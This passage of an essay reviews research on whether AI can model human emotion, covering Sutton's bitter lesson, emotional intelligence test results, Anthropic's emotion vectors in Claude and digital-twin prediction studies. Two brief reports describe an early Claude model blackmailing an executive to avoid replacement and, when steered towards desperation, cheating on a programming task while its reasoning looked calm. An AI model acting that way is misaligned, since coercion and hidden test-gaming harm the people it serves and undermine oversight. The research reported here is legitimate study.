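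The low standard of success is another reason to doubt that the theorem applies to people. At Scherer's imagined party, a program that always answered "anger" would be right more often than one that picked an emotion from the list at random. This isn't a strict counterexample, because the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow in size. But beating chance at predicting people is usually easy, while doing much better is hard.

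According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it somewhat important that the theorem covers only distributions a computer can sample quickly. This restriction excludes some distributions, but far too few. A computer can quickly produce meaningless strings that no person would write, or scramble data with a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse.

One way to repair the proof would be to find human behaviour that a machine cannot learn. People can follow instructions, so perhaps someone could carry out a scrambling procedure by hand. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited working memory and would need pen and paper, and that a machine might learn the procedure if it saw the intermediate steps. A machine could never learn to predict messages that someone had encrypted with a secret random key, but no other person could either, so this failure would hardly show that the machine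 was less than human.

Van Rooij and Olivia Guest, one of her co-authors, restated the theorem in 2026. To close the gap that Guerzhoy found, they would have to show that human behaviour itself is intractable to learn, not just that some distributions are.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. Human behaviour may still turn out to be intractable to learn, and nobody has shown that human-level AI is inevitable. He argues that a valid proof of impossibility must begin with a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Writing that definition in full would be a large step towards building a model of that behaviour.

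## Emotion knowledge learned from text, 2019 to 2026

Engineers built language models without writing such a definition. They wrote a learning method and supplied it with text, and the models learned about emotion from that text. The best-known argument for this approach is an essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped develop reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards.

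### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) described a pattern he saw across seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then levelled off. The breakthrough came later, from general methods, mainly search and learning, that made use of cheaper computing. The computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by searching through enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained facts about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

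The essay does not discuss emotion, but programs like EMA fit the pattern. Their short, hand-written rules worked in small scenes, but to go further they needed someone to describe the rest of the world.

Sutton's explanation resembles the argument from complexity. He called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and said their complexity is endless, which is close to the argument's first premise and to Denning's endless chain of contexts. But he concluded only that researchers should stop putting those contents in by hand and instead build methods that can find good approximations to them. On this view, the complexity of minds is a reason to give up on lists of variables, but not on AI.

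The lesson generalises from a handful of fields, most of which had clear feedback, such as a won game or a correct transcript. Emotion lacks such feedback. Language models avoid this problem by learning from a different task that always has a known answer.

### What predicting text rewards

In its first stage of training, a language model reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which is a word or piece of a word). It then receives a penalty that is larger the less probable it rated the actual next word. In bits, the penalty is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that word.

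Suppose that Anna has just overheard her friends in a story, and the next word is either "shouted" or "laughed". In half of such stories, the earlier pages show her as quick to anger, and she shouts 90% of the time. In the other half she laughs most things off, and she laughs 90% of the time. A model that ignores her temper can do no better than give each word 50%, for a penalty of 1 bit. A model that keeps track of her temper pays on average:

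0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the penalty, so it favours keeping track of emotions. Programmers don't have to define anger or specify the clues that reveal it. The clues may be slammed doors, short replies or a quarrel forty pages earlier, in combinations that no programmer would think to list.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, give much the same explanation in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They point out that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Developers later train the model to play an assistant, but they cannot specify what the assistant should do in every possible situation. The model fills the gaps with what it has already learned about people. Turing's argument from informality of behaviour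 also started from the fact that no one can write rules for every situation. Anthropic's plainer account of the research, also titled *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), compares the model to a method actor who has to get inside a character's head.

Training on text can only reward a model for tracking what affects the words. Writers describe what they think people feel, so a model may learn stereotypes of emotion, much as people posing an emotion make textbook faces that they seldom make in real life.

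Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that language models are about mimicking people, and that mimicking what people say is not really building a model of the world. That may be a serious criticism of them as a route to general intelligence, but it is much less serious here, because a behavioural model is supposed to reproduce what people say and do.

His other complaint, that models stop learning, matters more. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed hold that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must continually update its approximations of it. An ordinary language model's parameters stop changing when its training ends. The model can use news of Anna's latest quarrel if someone mentions it in the conversation, but it does not keep learning about her as a friend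 would.

### Emotional intelligence tests

Psychologists measure people's knowledge of emotion with tests that have right and wrong answers. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?* includes a typical question, in which Alex is walking home from work and suddenly feels fear. The test-taker has to choose the most likely cause. The correct answer is footsteps in a dark alley, and the other options are forgotten office keys, the sound of laughter, and a barking dog behind a fence.

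In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five tests of this kind to six language models: OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Microsoft's Copilot 365 and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the studies that first validated the tests.

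| What the test-taker has to choose | Models | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The most effective action for someone in an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| What someone most likely feels, or what caused a feeling | 78% | 60% |
| Two words for a mixed or changing emotion | 85% | 67% |
| Helpful thoughts about one's own trouble at work | 86% | 56% |
| How to deal with an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% |

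Every model beat the human average by more than one standard deviation. Questions that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, with a correlation of 0.46 across 105 questions. Schlegel and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models may use the clues in the text in similar ways.

The comparison makes the models look a little better than they are. The people were mostly students, with online workers for one test, and experienced counsellors might have done better. The answer keys also come from experts or from theory. In the second test in the table, appraisal theory determines what a character should feel, so a high score partly means agreeing with appraisal theorists, whose books may well be in a language model's training data. The key for the last test comes from a theory of conflict management. In one question on that test, a colleague who has just lost his job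 starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. Kind people could reasonably disagree about whether to cancel the meeting or risk being late for it.

The models may also have seen the questions before, because the full lists for several of the tests are online. Schlegel and colleagues did not rule this out, but they also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests and gave both versions to 467 people, who averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones. This makes the concern less worrying, because a program that had only memorised old answers could hardly have written such similar tests. The averages matched partly by luck, since people's scores rose from 69% to 93% on ChatGPT-4's version of one test and fell from 68% to 47% on its version of another. ChatGPT-4 could write a useful first draft of a test, but psychologists would still have had to try it out and correct it.

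The tests leave out one of the hardest parts of dealing with emotion, because someone has already picked out the relevant facts and put them into a few sentences. In one question, Rachel goes to a concert with friends, feels like singing, closes her eyes when her favourite song begins and wishes the moment could last for ever. Nearly every detail is a clue to her feelings. Nobody has selected the details of Anna's evening in this way, and Dreyfus thought that picking out what matters was the real problem. The tests also don't require a model to remember a particular person or ask follow-up questions. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations are more ambiguous, and that even small changes in wording can disrupt a model's performance.

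Culture is another limit. The tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and the models learned mostly from Western text, so an answer marked correct on these tests might be rude in another culture.

The scores date from the winter of 2024 to 2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. Schlegel and colleagues thought later models might well match or improve on these scores, as later models had on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Another test of emotional understanding, EQ-Bench, provides some evidence for this. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, Alsadhan (2026) reports that models' EQ-Bench scores correlate at 0.97 with their scores on a broad exam of general knowledge. If that correlation still holds, newer models should also do better on emotional questions. Such a high correlation also makes it doubtful that EQ-Bench measures a separate emotional skill.

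Writing in someone's voice is harder than choosing an answer. Alsadhan had six models write 60,000 short posts in English, each expressing one of ten emotions without naming it. Programs trained to recognise emotions in one kind of post, human or model-written, did poorly on the other. Alsadhan plausibly concludes that models express emotion differently from people, though the instructions may explain part of the gap. People writing online can say "I'm so sad", so a program trained on their posts may have learned to look for such words, which the models were told not to use. The results also cover only models from 2024 and early 2025.

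### Emotion vectors in Claude

A test score reveals nothing about how a model reached its answers. Sofroniew and colleagues looked inside one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and published their results in April 2026. As a language model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list at each of its many layers. The researchers wanted to know whether particular patterns in these numbers corresponded to particular emotions. They started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and went through the following steps:

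1. Claude wrote paragraph-long stories in which a character felt each emotion. There were 12 stories on each of 100 topics, which makes 1,200 stories for each word and about 205,000 in all.
2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. They skipped the first 49 tokens of each story, since the emotion might not be clear yet, and averaged the rest.
3. For each emotion, they averaged the results from all its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions.
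4. They removed the main patterns of variation that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

The result for each word is an emotion vector, a direction in the model's internal activity. In a simplified example, each list might have only three numbers. If the stories about fear averaged (5, 2, 1) and the stories about all emotions averaged (3, 2, 2), the vector for "afraid" would be the difference, (2, 0, −1). The score for how strongly a new passage activates this vector is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. A passage with activations (6, 2, 1) scores 12 + 0 − 1 = 11, and one with (3, 2, 3) scores 6 + 0 − 3 = 3.

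Because Claude wrote the stories, the vectors could have captured its writing habits instead of emotions. The researchers therefore tested them on a large collection of other documents, and each vector responded most strongly to passages that clearly involved its emotion. They also wrote prompts that suggested an emotion without naming it. The "angry" vector responded to one in which a user's coworker had taken credit for the user's work for months and had just won a promotion for it.

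Anna has the same complaint about Tom. A hand-written program in the OCC style could calculate her anger only after someone had entered what she wanted, whom she blamed and how badly he had behaved. Claude worked from a few ordinary sentences and did not need those entries.

### One number and sixty-four activities

To test whether the vectors were just responding to emotional words, the researchers used prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user reports taking a given dose, in milligrams, of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active.

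In a second version, the user's pain has gone, and the user feels great and wants help getting more. The researchers compared doses of 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg. The early layers showed no clear difference, but in the later layers the "terrified" vector was much more active for the larger dose. The user's mood was the same in both cases, so the model must have combined the number with the rest of the sentence. Emotional vocabulary doesn't easily explain this result, but the comparison doesn't show whether the vector represents fear or simply danger.

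The researchers also tested whether the vectors affect what the model does. They listed 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping defraud elderly people of their savings. Claude chose between the activities in every possible pair, and the researchers used its choices to calculate an Elo rating for each activity, as chess federations do for players. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and the fraud scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low ones (−0.74).

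A correlation could arise without the vectors having any influence, so the researchers tested their effect by steering the model. They added an emotion vector to its activations while it read half of the activities, and left the other half unsteered. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time over a rival would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, those with stronger correlations in the first experiment generally had larger effects in the second.

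The experiment shows that the vectors can influence choices. It is weaker evidence of how much they do so in normal use, because the added vector was half as large as the model's typical activations. The later experiments used at most a fifth of that strength and still had large effects. In one, an early version of the model played an office assistant that discovers it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. It used blackmail 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards desperation and away from calm raised the rate to 72%, while steering the other way lowered it to zero.

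The result most relevant to competent response is that Claude does more than echo the user's mood, and seems to prepare a reply with a suitable tone of its own. To test whose emotion the vectors represent, the researchers wrote eight prompts in which a suitable reply would differ in tone from the user's message, such as a complaint that Claude's last answer was useless. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with their activity just before the reply. The activity just before the reply was a good guide to the emotional tone of what Claude then wrote, and "loving" rose in all eight cases.

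Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions". They explicitly do not claim that Claude feels anything or that its mechanisms resemble a brain's. They also do not claim that emotions have a special status, since they expect the same method to find vectors for hunger or tiredness. They stress that a decision like blackmail has many causes besides the vectors they studied.

### How many dimensions?

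The vectors offer a new way to approach the old dispute about whether emotion has 27 dimensions or three. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the main ways in which their 171 vectors differ. The first roughly matched how pleasant an emotion is, and the second how intense it is. Psychologists usually find the same two dimensions first. Together, these two accounted for only 41% of the variation among the vectors, so most of the differences between emotion words lie along other dimensions.

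Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, studied smaller models whose parameters anyone can download, mainly Meta's Llama 3.1. They used neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, so that mainly the emotion varied, and looked for the directions that best captured the differences. They could interpret the first four. One separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions, and the others seemed to reflect control, the urge to approach or avoid something, and arousal. But they used 50 directions for much of their analysis and 40 to steer the models.

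The researchers chose those two figures, and fewer dimensions might have been enough. Still, 50 is small compared with the 4,096 numbers this version of Llama 3.1 uses to represent each token. It is also in the same general range as Cowen and Keltner's 27.

A psychological argument also suggests that two dimensions are too few. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, looks for pairs of emotions that differ in only one respect. Fear and anxiety may be equally unpleasant and intense, but fear concerns a present threat and anxiety a vague future one. Guilt concerns something one did, while shame concerns the kind of person one is. A model without the relevant dimension could not represent the difference. Zare finds seven such families of dimensions and leaves the list open. If this is right, representing emotion takes more than a handful of numbers, but perhaps a few dozen would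 be enough.

Describing a feeling may take 50 numbers, but working out which feeling a situation calls for takes vastly more. Reichman and colleagues found that on average, about 75% of the neurons in each layer of Llama could distinguish a given one of Ekman's six emotions from the others with high accuracy. For sadness, the figure was 98%. Emotion seems to be spread through almost the whole network, whose 8 billion parameters also do everything else the model does. Some of the complexity that critics pointed to is still there, but the model learned it from text, so nobody had to write it by hand.

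The same study also tested the models on human writing in other languages, including Spanish tweets, German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Italian comments and Hindi stories. The directions for each emotion, including anger, were similar across languages, and steering usually worked, though least well in Hindi. These results do not show that the models can predict what would make someone angry in Delhi but not in Berlin. Even within these datasets, a simple classifier that used the shared dimensions identified the labelled emotion only about 40% to 47% of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

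### Concepts without an emotional life

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think Sofroniew and colleagues found concepts of emotions and gave them too grand a name. They argue partly from brain research. The same emotion produces different patterns of brain activity in different people and on different occasions, because people construct it anew each time through appraisal. A single, consistent vector for fear therefore looks to them more like the meaning of a word than an emotional process.

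They are probably right that the vectors are concepts, and Sofroniew and colleagues use that word themselves. The contrast with the brain is less clear than it seems, because the researchers averaged 1,200 stories to get each vector, and an average is a single direction however much the stories differ. Brain scanners also blur the activity of many thousands of cells, while the Anthropic researchers could read every number in the model. Even if human signatures do vary more, this would only show that Claude and people work differently, and a behavioural model can give the right answers by a different method.

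Goldenberg and Gross's other reason is that emotions reorganise how people think. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last until the danger has passed. They see nothing like this in Claude, whose emotion vectors influence the next word as any other feature of the context would. But Sofroniew and colleagues did not measure how the vectors affect the model's attention, so this part of the objection is untested. Goldenberg and Gross would accept that a language model had emotions if someone found lasting changes of this kind in it, even if it had no body or conscious feelings.

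The evidence on lasting changes mostly favours them so far. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Claude's vectors follow whatever emotion is relevant to the current words, whether it belongs to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. When a text returns to an earlier character, the model can retrieve that character's emotion from the earlier text. This may be enough to keep a story consistent, but it is different from being in a mood.

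Zare argues that a system with an emotional character of its own would need three things that emotion concepts do not supply: a body or something like one, so that events can be good or bad for it; a continuous history; and a sense of self that ties that history to lasting values. Anna's anger at her friends matters to her because she has to see them again. A language model can describe that anger well without having any friends to lose. This difference is a good reason to distinguish knowing about emotions from having an emotional economy, in which feelings compete, build up and change what someone cares about. But it does not imply that the model will be wrong about Anna, since a doctor can know a great deal about a pain without having felt it.

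Another objection is that learning only replaces one thing nobody understands with another. Schlegel and colleagues call the models black boxes and warn that this makes later versions hard to predict. Sofroniew and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for a lasting record of each speaker's emotion. They trained a program to detect one of 15 emotions from the model's activations, and it was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, it responded to passages with little emotional content. It had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues, and the researchers could not say whether a lasting record exists.

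Even so, a language model is much easier to study than a brain. Researchers can record all of its activity, run the same sentence again and change one pattern to see what happens. Not understanding how a model works is a bigger problem for trusting it than for building it. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards desperation in a programming task, it cheated more often, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

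### What is left of the complexity argument

A learning method can find useful regularities in emotion without anyone listing the variables. Critics may be right that there are too many to list, and Sutton agreed, but the critics are wrong to assume that somebody has to list them. The same results count against Boden's view that AI first needs a complete theory of psychology, since nobody had one in 2024, when six language models outscored people on tests of emotional knowledge. They also count against part of Denning's case. People cannot state everything they know about grief or embarrassment, but they reveal much of it when they write about other things, and a model can learn from that.

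The argument still holds as a claim about complete models. A model that learns from text misses what the text leaves out, including what people hide, never notice or have no words for. Training on more novels and messages will not reveal what happened to Anna last week if nobody wrote it down. The results also do not rule out a more modest practical worry, that models may be much less competent in long conversations or unfamiliar cultures than on a multiple-choice test.

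These studies also don't show how well a model can predict what a particular person feels. Schlegel and colleagues compared the models' answers with an answer key, and the Anthropic researchers compared patterns inside Claude with the meanings of words. Alex, Rachel and the user with the painkillers are all fictional, so the researchers couldn't ask them what they felt.

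## Predicting groups and individuals with language models, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have also tested how well language models predict real people's responses. A model answers survey questions or takes part in an experiment in someone's place, and the researchers compare its answers with human ones. So far, the models have predicted groups much better than individuals. Their answers are quick and cheap to produce, and companies already sell them to market researchers. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) mentions that one of these companies, Simile, raised $100 million in February 2026.

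### Seventy experiments

In a typical survey experiment, some participants read one message, others read a different message or none, and everyone answers the same question. The treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 such experiments from the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, descriptions of imaginary Americans along with the messages and questions. They then averaged its answers for each message and compared the averages.

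The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on nearly the same archive, reported a correlation of 0.85. Those predictions were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of many people. GPT-4 had probably not just memorised the results, because the correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended.

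The predicted sizes of the effects were less accurate. Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology who was not involved, notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Predictions can be this far off and still correlate highly with the real effects. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is doubled. A charity choosing between the messages would still pick the best one. But a researcher who planned an experiment around the predictions would recruit only about a quarter of the people needed, because halving the effect quadruples the number required. Halving every prediction would fix this in the example, though the right correction might differ for a new topic.

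Ashokkumar and colleagues also tried a harder set of 15 megastudies, large projects that test many treatments at once. The correlations were lower, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. According to Bickley, GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples, and combining its forecasts with human ones worked better than either alone.

These are good results for aggregate prediction, but a model that correctly predicts that an apology calms people more than an excuse does may be unable to predict whether Anna would accept an apology.

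### Averages without the spread

The models are weaker at predicting how a group's reactions will be distributed. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared human and model answers in four collections of data covering more than 400,000 people. In their main collection, the average answers of people and models correlated at 0.78 across questions. But in three of the four collections, the models' answers to a typical question were bunched together, with a standard deviation only 50% to 65% of the human figure. The models often got the shape of the distribution wrong as well.

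A model with this fault might correctly predict that anger is the most common reaction at Scherer's imagined party but leave out most of the guests who would be amused. This may not matter much to a company that wants to know its customers' average opinion, but it matters a great deal to anyone who needs to know how many people will be furious.

### Centaur

GPT-4 learned about people from general text, but in 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a model trained on records of psychology experiments. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, the researchers started with the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it further on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than the original model did. It also generalized to new tasks and subjects.

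Some cognitive scientists have objected that predicting choices does not explain them, and that a model may give the same answer as a person through a different process. This is a fair criticism of Centaur as a theory of the mind, but a weaker one of Centaur as a model of behaviour.

Binz and colleagues found a more relevant limit in a second project, which tested many models on a larger collection of experiments. Training a text predictor to be a helpful assistant made its choices less like people's. Telling an ordinary chatbot to play a particular person also did not improve its predictions of individuals.

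The benefits of training on experiments do not always extend to new studies. Ahn and colleagues examined another model, Socrates, whose developers had trained it on the results of 210 social science experiments. After removing the average answer to each question, they found that the model explained 7.6% of the remaining variation between people in studies it had been trained on and 0.7% in studies it had not. Socrates had probably learned a lot about those particular studies but little about how people differ.

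### What 85% means

The best-known attempt to predict individuals comes from Joon Sung Park, a computer scientist at Stanford, and colleagues. In 2024 they had an AI interview 1,052 Americans, chosen to represent the population, for two hours each. For each person, they gave a language model the interview transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, and had it answer questions as that person. The questions came from a personality test and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The model also played economic games, which involve choices about money, as each person.

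The Decoder's *1,000 AI agents can now predict human behavior with 85% accuracy* reported the main result in its headline, which is easy to misread. People do not always give the same answer twice, so Park and colleagues asked everyone the same questions again two weeks later and used each person's own consistency as the yardstick:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the agent got right ÷ share the person repeated two weeks later

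Suppose Anna answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. An agent that matches 68 of her original answers scores 68 ÷ 80 = 0.85, even though it got 32 of the 100 answers wrong.

Dividing accuracy by consistency is reasonable, because we shouldn't expect an agent to predict Anna's answers better than Anna does. But the score can exceed 1. Suppose Anna answers yes to a question 80% of the time, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. An agent that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time and score 0.80 ÷ 0.68 = 1.18.

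Kinzinger and Hartmann give figures from the retitled 2026 version of the paper. On the General Social Survey, agents that knew only demographic facts scored 0.74, which serves as a baseline. Agents with only the interviews scored 0.83, and agents with both the interviews and survey answers scored 0.86. Most of the 85% therefore came from demographic facts, and the two-hour interviews added about nine points. The agents scored 0.80 on the personality test and 0.66 on the economic games.

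### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues at Columbia University ran a more demanding test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They used digital twins, language models each given one person's past answers and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Each person had spent nearly two and a half hours answering over 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, money and background. The researchers then invited these people back for 19 new studies, which they had registered in advance, and gave the twins the same questions. The studies had 1,784 human participants and measured 164 outcomes, including how willing someone was to share an article and how likely they were to apply for a particular job.

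*Science Advances* published the work in 2026. To find out what the personal data added, the researchers also tested models that knew less.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.001 |

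The twins were only 1.4 percentage points more accurate than a model given no information about the person, and not significantly more accurate than a model given fourteen facts. The personal data improved the correlation more clearly, but 0.197 is still low. Squaring it shows that the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation in people's answers to a typical question. Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

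The twins were not especially good at predicting averages either. Their average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error you would expect from asking ten random people. They also had consistent biases. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people they're based on* gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman rather than as the woman it is supposed to copy. The twins were more accurate for well-educated people with high incomes, more optimistic than people about technology and human behaviour, and too rational.

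Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that newer models were also more rational than people. When asked about a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own, about 45% of people typically refuse it, while the digital twins refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time, depending on the model. Newer models may reduce the problem, but not all of them do. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 human biases that Zhang and Ma tested, while Gemma 4 reproduced only five.

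### How 75% and 0.2 fit together

The twins tested by Peng and colleagues had an accuracy of 75%, which sounds good, but a correlation of only 0.2, which sounds poor. The study measured accuracy by how far a twin's answer was from the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible miss is 4 points, so a twin that misses by 1 point scores 75%.

Suppose six people rate how angry they would be if friends gossiped about them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (furious). The numbers are invented.

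| Person | Own answer | Twin's answer | Points missed by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Clara | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| David | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ella | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Farah | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The twins miss by 6 points in total, or 1 point each on average, so their accuracy is 75%. To get the correlation, take each answer's distance from the average, which is 3 for both the people and the twins. Multiply the two distances for each person and add up the results, which gives 1, because only Ella and her twin both differ from the average. The squared distances add up to 10 for the people and 2 for the twins, so:

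correlation = 1 ÷ √(10 × 2) ≈ 0.22

A program that answered 3 for everybody would also miss by 6 points and have an accuracy of 75%, without using any information about the people. Guesses near the middle get high accuracy because most answers are close to it. Correlation measures whether predictions capture differences between people, such as Farah being angrier than Anna, and these twins' predictions don't. The twins' answers also vary much less than people's do, like those of the models Ahn and colleagues studied.

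### Why Park and Peng seem to disagree

Much of the difference between the two projects comes from how they scored their agents. Park and colleagues used people's consistency as a yardstick and calculated correlations across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. Suppose people rate how angry they would be about a stolen bicycle, a late bus and a lost pen. Nearly everyone will put the bicycle first and the pen last, so twins that all give the average answer to each question will correlate highly with nearly everyone's three answers. But because these twins all give the same rating for the bicycle, they can't be used to predict who would be angriest about it.

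Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds of correlation for the same twins. The correlations across one person's answers were medium to large. Most of the correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Ahn and colleagues predicted each person's answers from the average of everybody else's. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.45 with the person's answers across questions, compared with 0.34 for the language model's predictions. A high correlation across one person's answers is therefore poor evidence that a model can predict how that person differs from others.

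The same group at Columbia had already tested their twins with a method closer to Park's. On survey questions and experiments that the researchers had held back, the twins averaged 72% accuracy, with partial credit for near misses. That was 88% of what people scored against their own earlier answers. Twins built from the same answers therefore scored 88% in one study and 0.20 in another, which is strong evidence that much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of score.

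The tests also used different tasks and data. Both early tests relied on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data, while Peng and colleagues used many new questions and materials. An interview can record things that questionnaires leave out, such as how someone talks about their family. This may be why Park's interviews added nine points over demographic facts alone, while 500 survey answers added almost nothing. Another possible reason is that the interviews covered some of the same subjects as the test questions. Peng and colleagues raise this possibility but note that outsiders cannot check it because the data are not public.

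### More answers, or the right ones

If individual prediction fails for lack of information, giving a twin more information should help. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested this with the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same people repeatedly over 41 years. They built twins of 500 participants, gave them more and more of each person's answers, and tested them on 183 questions whose answers the twins had not seen. They repeated this with three language models and several ways of presenting the data, which produced 2.1 million answers.

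More information did help, but with diminishing returns, as three-quarters of the questions provided most of the benefit. Giving a model the person's raw answers worked better than a written summary of them. Letting it reason before answering improved the correlation but not the accuracy. The best accuracy was 78.8%, only slightly above that of Peng's twins, but the best correlation was 0.59, about three times theirs. Kinzinger and Hartmann calculated the correlation across people for each question, as Peng and colleagues did.

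The correlation of 0.59 overstates performance a little because it comes from the best of 60 set-ups. Still, it corresponds to about 35% of the variation, compared with Peng's 4%. The subject matter probably explains most of the gap. The panel asks about work, family, household equipment and how people spend their time, and answers to such questions are closely connected. For example, knowing that someone has a full-time job and two small children helps much more in predicting how they spend their weekday afternoons than in predicting whether they would share a misleading article.

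Zhang and Ma's results also suggest that relevance matters more than quantity. When twins answered a personality questionnaire, those given only the most relevant earlier answers did nearly as well as those given everything. Lundberg and colleagues had found something similar when they interviewed families, each of which seemed to need different questions.

### The retest benchmark

Ahn and colleagues reanalysed Peng's data to measure how much of the difference between individuals the twins fail to predict. They subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the people's answers and the twins' answers. What remains is how far each person's answer is from the average. The twins explained 3.05% of this variation.

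The same people had taken part of an earlier survey twice, and the researchers used those answers to estimate how much of the variation a twin could have explained. About 53.6% of the variation was stable from one occasion to the next. By Spearman's reasoning, this stable share, called the reliability of the answers, limits how much of the variation any description of a person's lasting views could explain.

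The personal data did help the twins predict individuals' answers. When the researchers randomly swapped the data between participants 10,000 times, the share explained never rose above 0.03%. But 3.05% is only about a seventeenth of 53.6%. The best way of presenting the data raised the share to 4.4%, and further training of the model lowered it to 2.3%. For four questions from American election surveys, the share was 10.8%, mostly because a person's other political answers predict their party and ideology well.

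Ahn and colleagues argue that richer personal data cannot close the gap, because such data describe what a person is like in general, while most of the twins' error was specific to a combination of person and question. In their analysis, lasting differences in how hard people were to predict accounted for 4.9% of the variation in error size, and combinations of person and question accounted for 44%.

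That is good evidence that the twins were not simply failing with a few unusual people, but weaker evidence about what more data could do. A fixed description of Anna can still lead to different predictions for different questions. If it mentions that a friend once betrayed her confidence, a model can use this for a question about gossip and ignore it for a question about buses. The German results show that models can do this when the record contains the right facts.

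About half of the variation was stable enough for people to repeat it, but the twins did not predict it. Passing moods and careless answers cannot explain that half, so something lasting about the people must produce it. Either the 500 answers left it out or the models failed to use it. This supports the first premise of the argument from complexity, at least for current data and methods, because even a list of variables as long as 500 answers was clearly not enough. It also shows that the models have not reached the barrier, since they still have much regular behaviour to learn.

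The benchmark is rough because it comes from the earlier survey, and people may have been more or less consistent in the 19 new studies. Participants may also have remembered some of their first answers, which would make them look more stable than they are. The answers that changed may still be predictable. If Anna answers differently after a bad night, a model given that information might predict the change, although it could not do so from any list of her lasting traits.

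### Attitudes are not reactions

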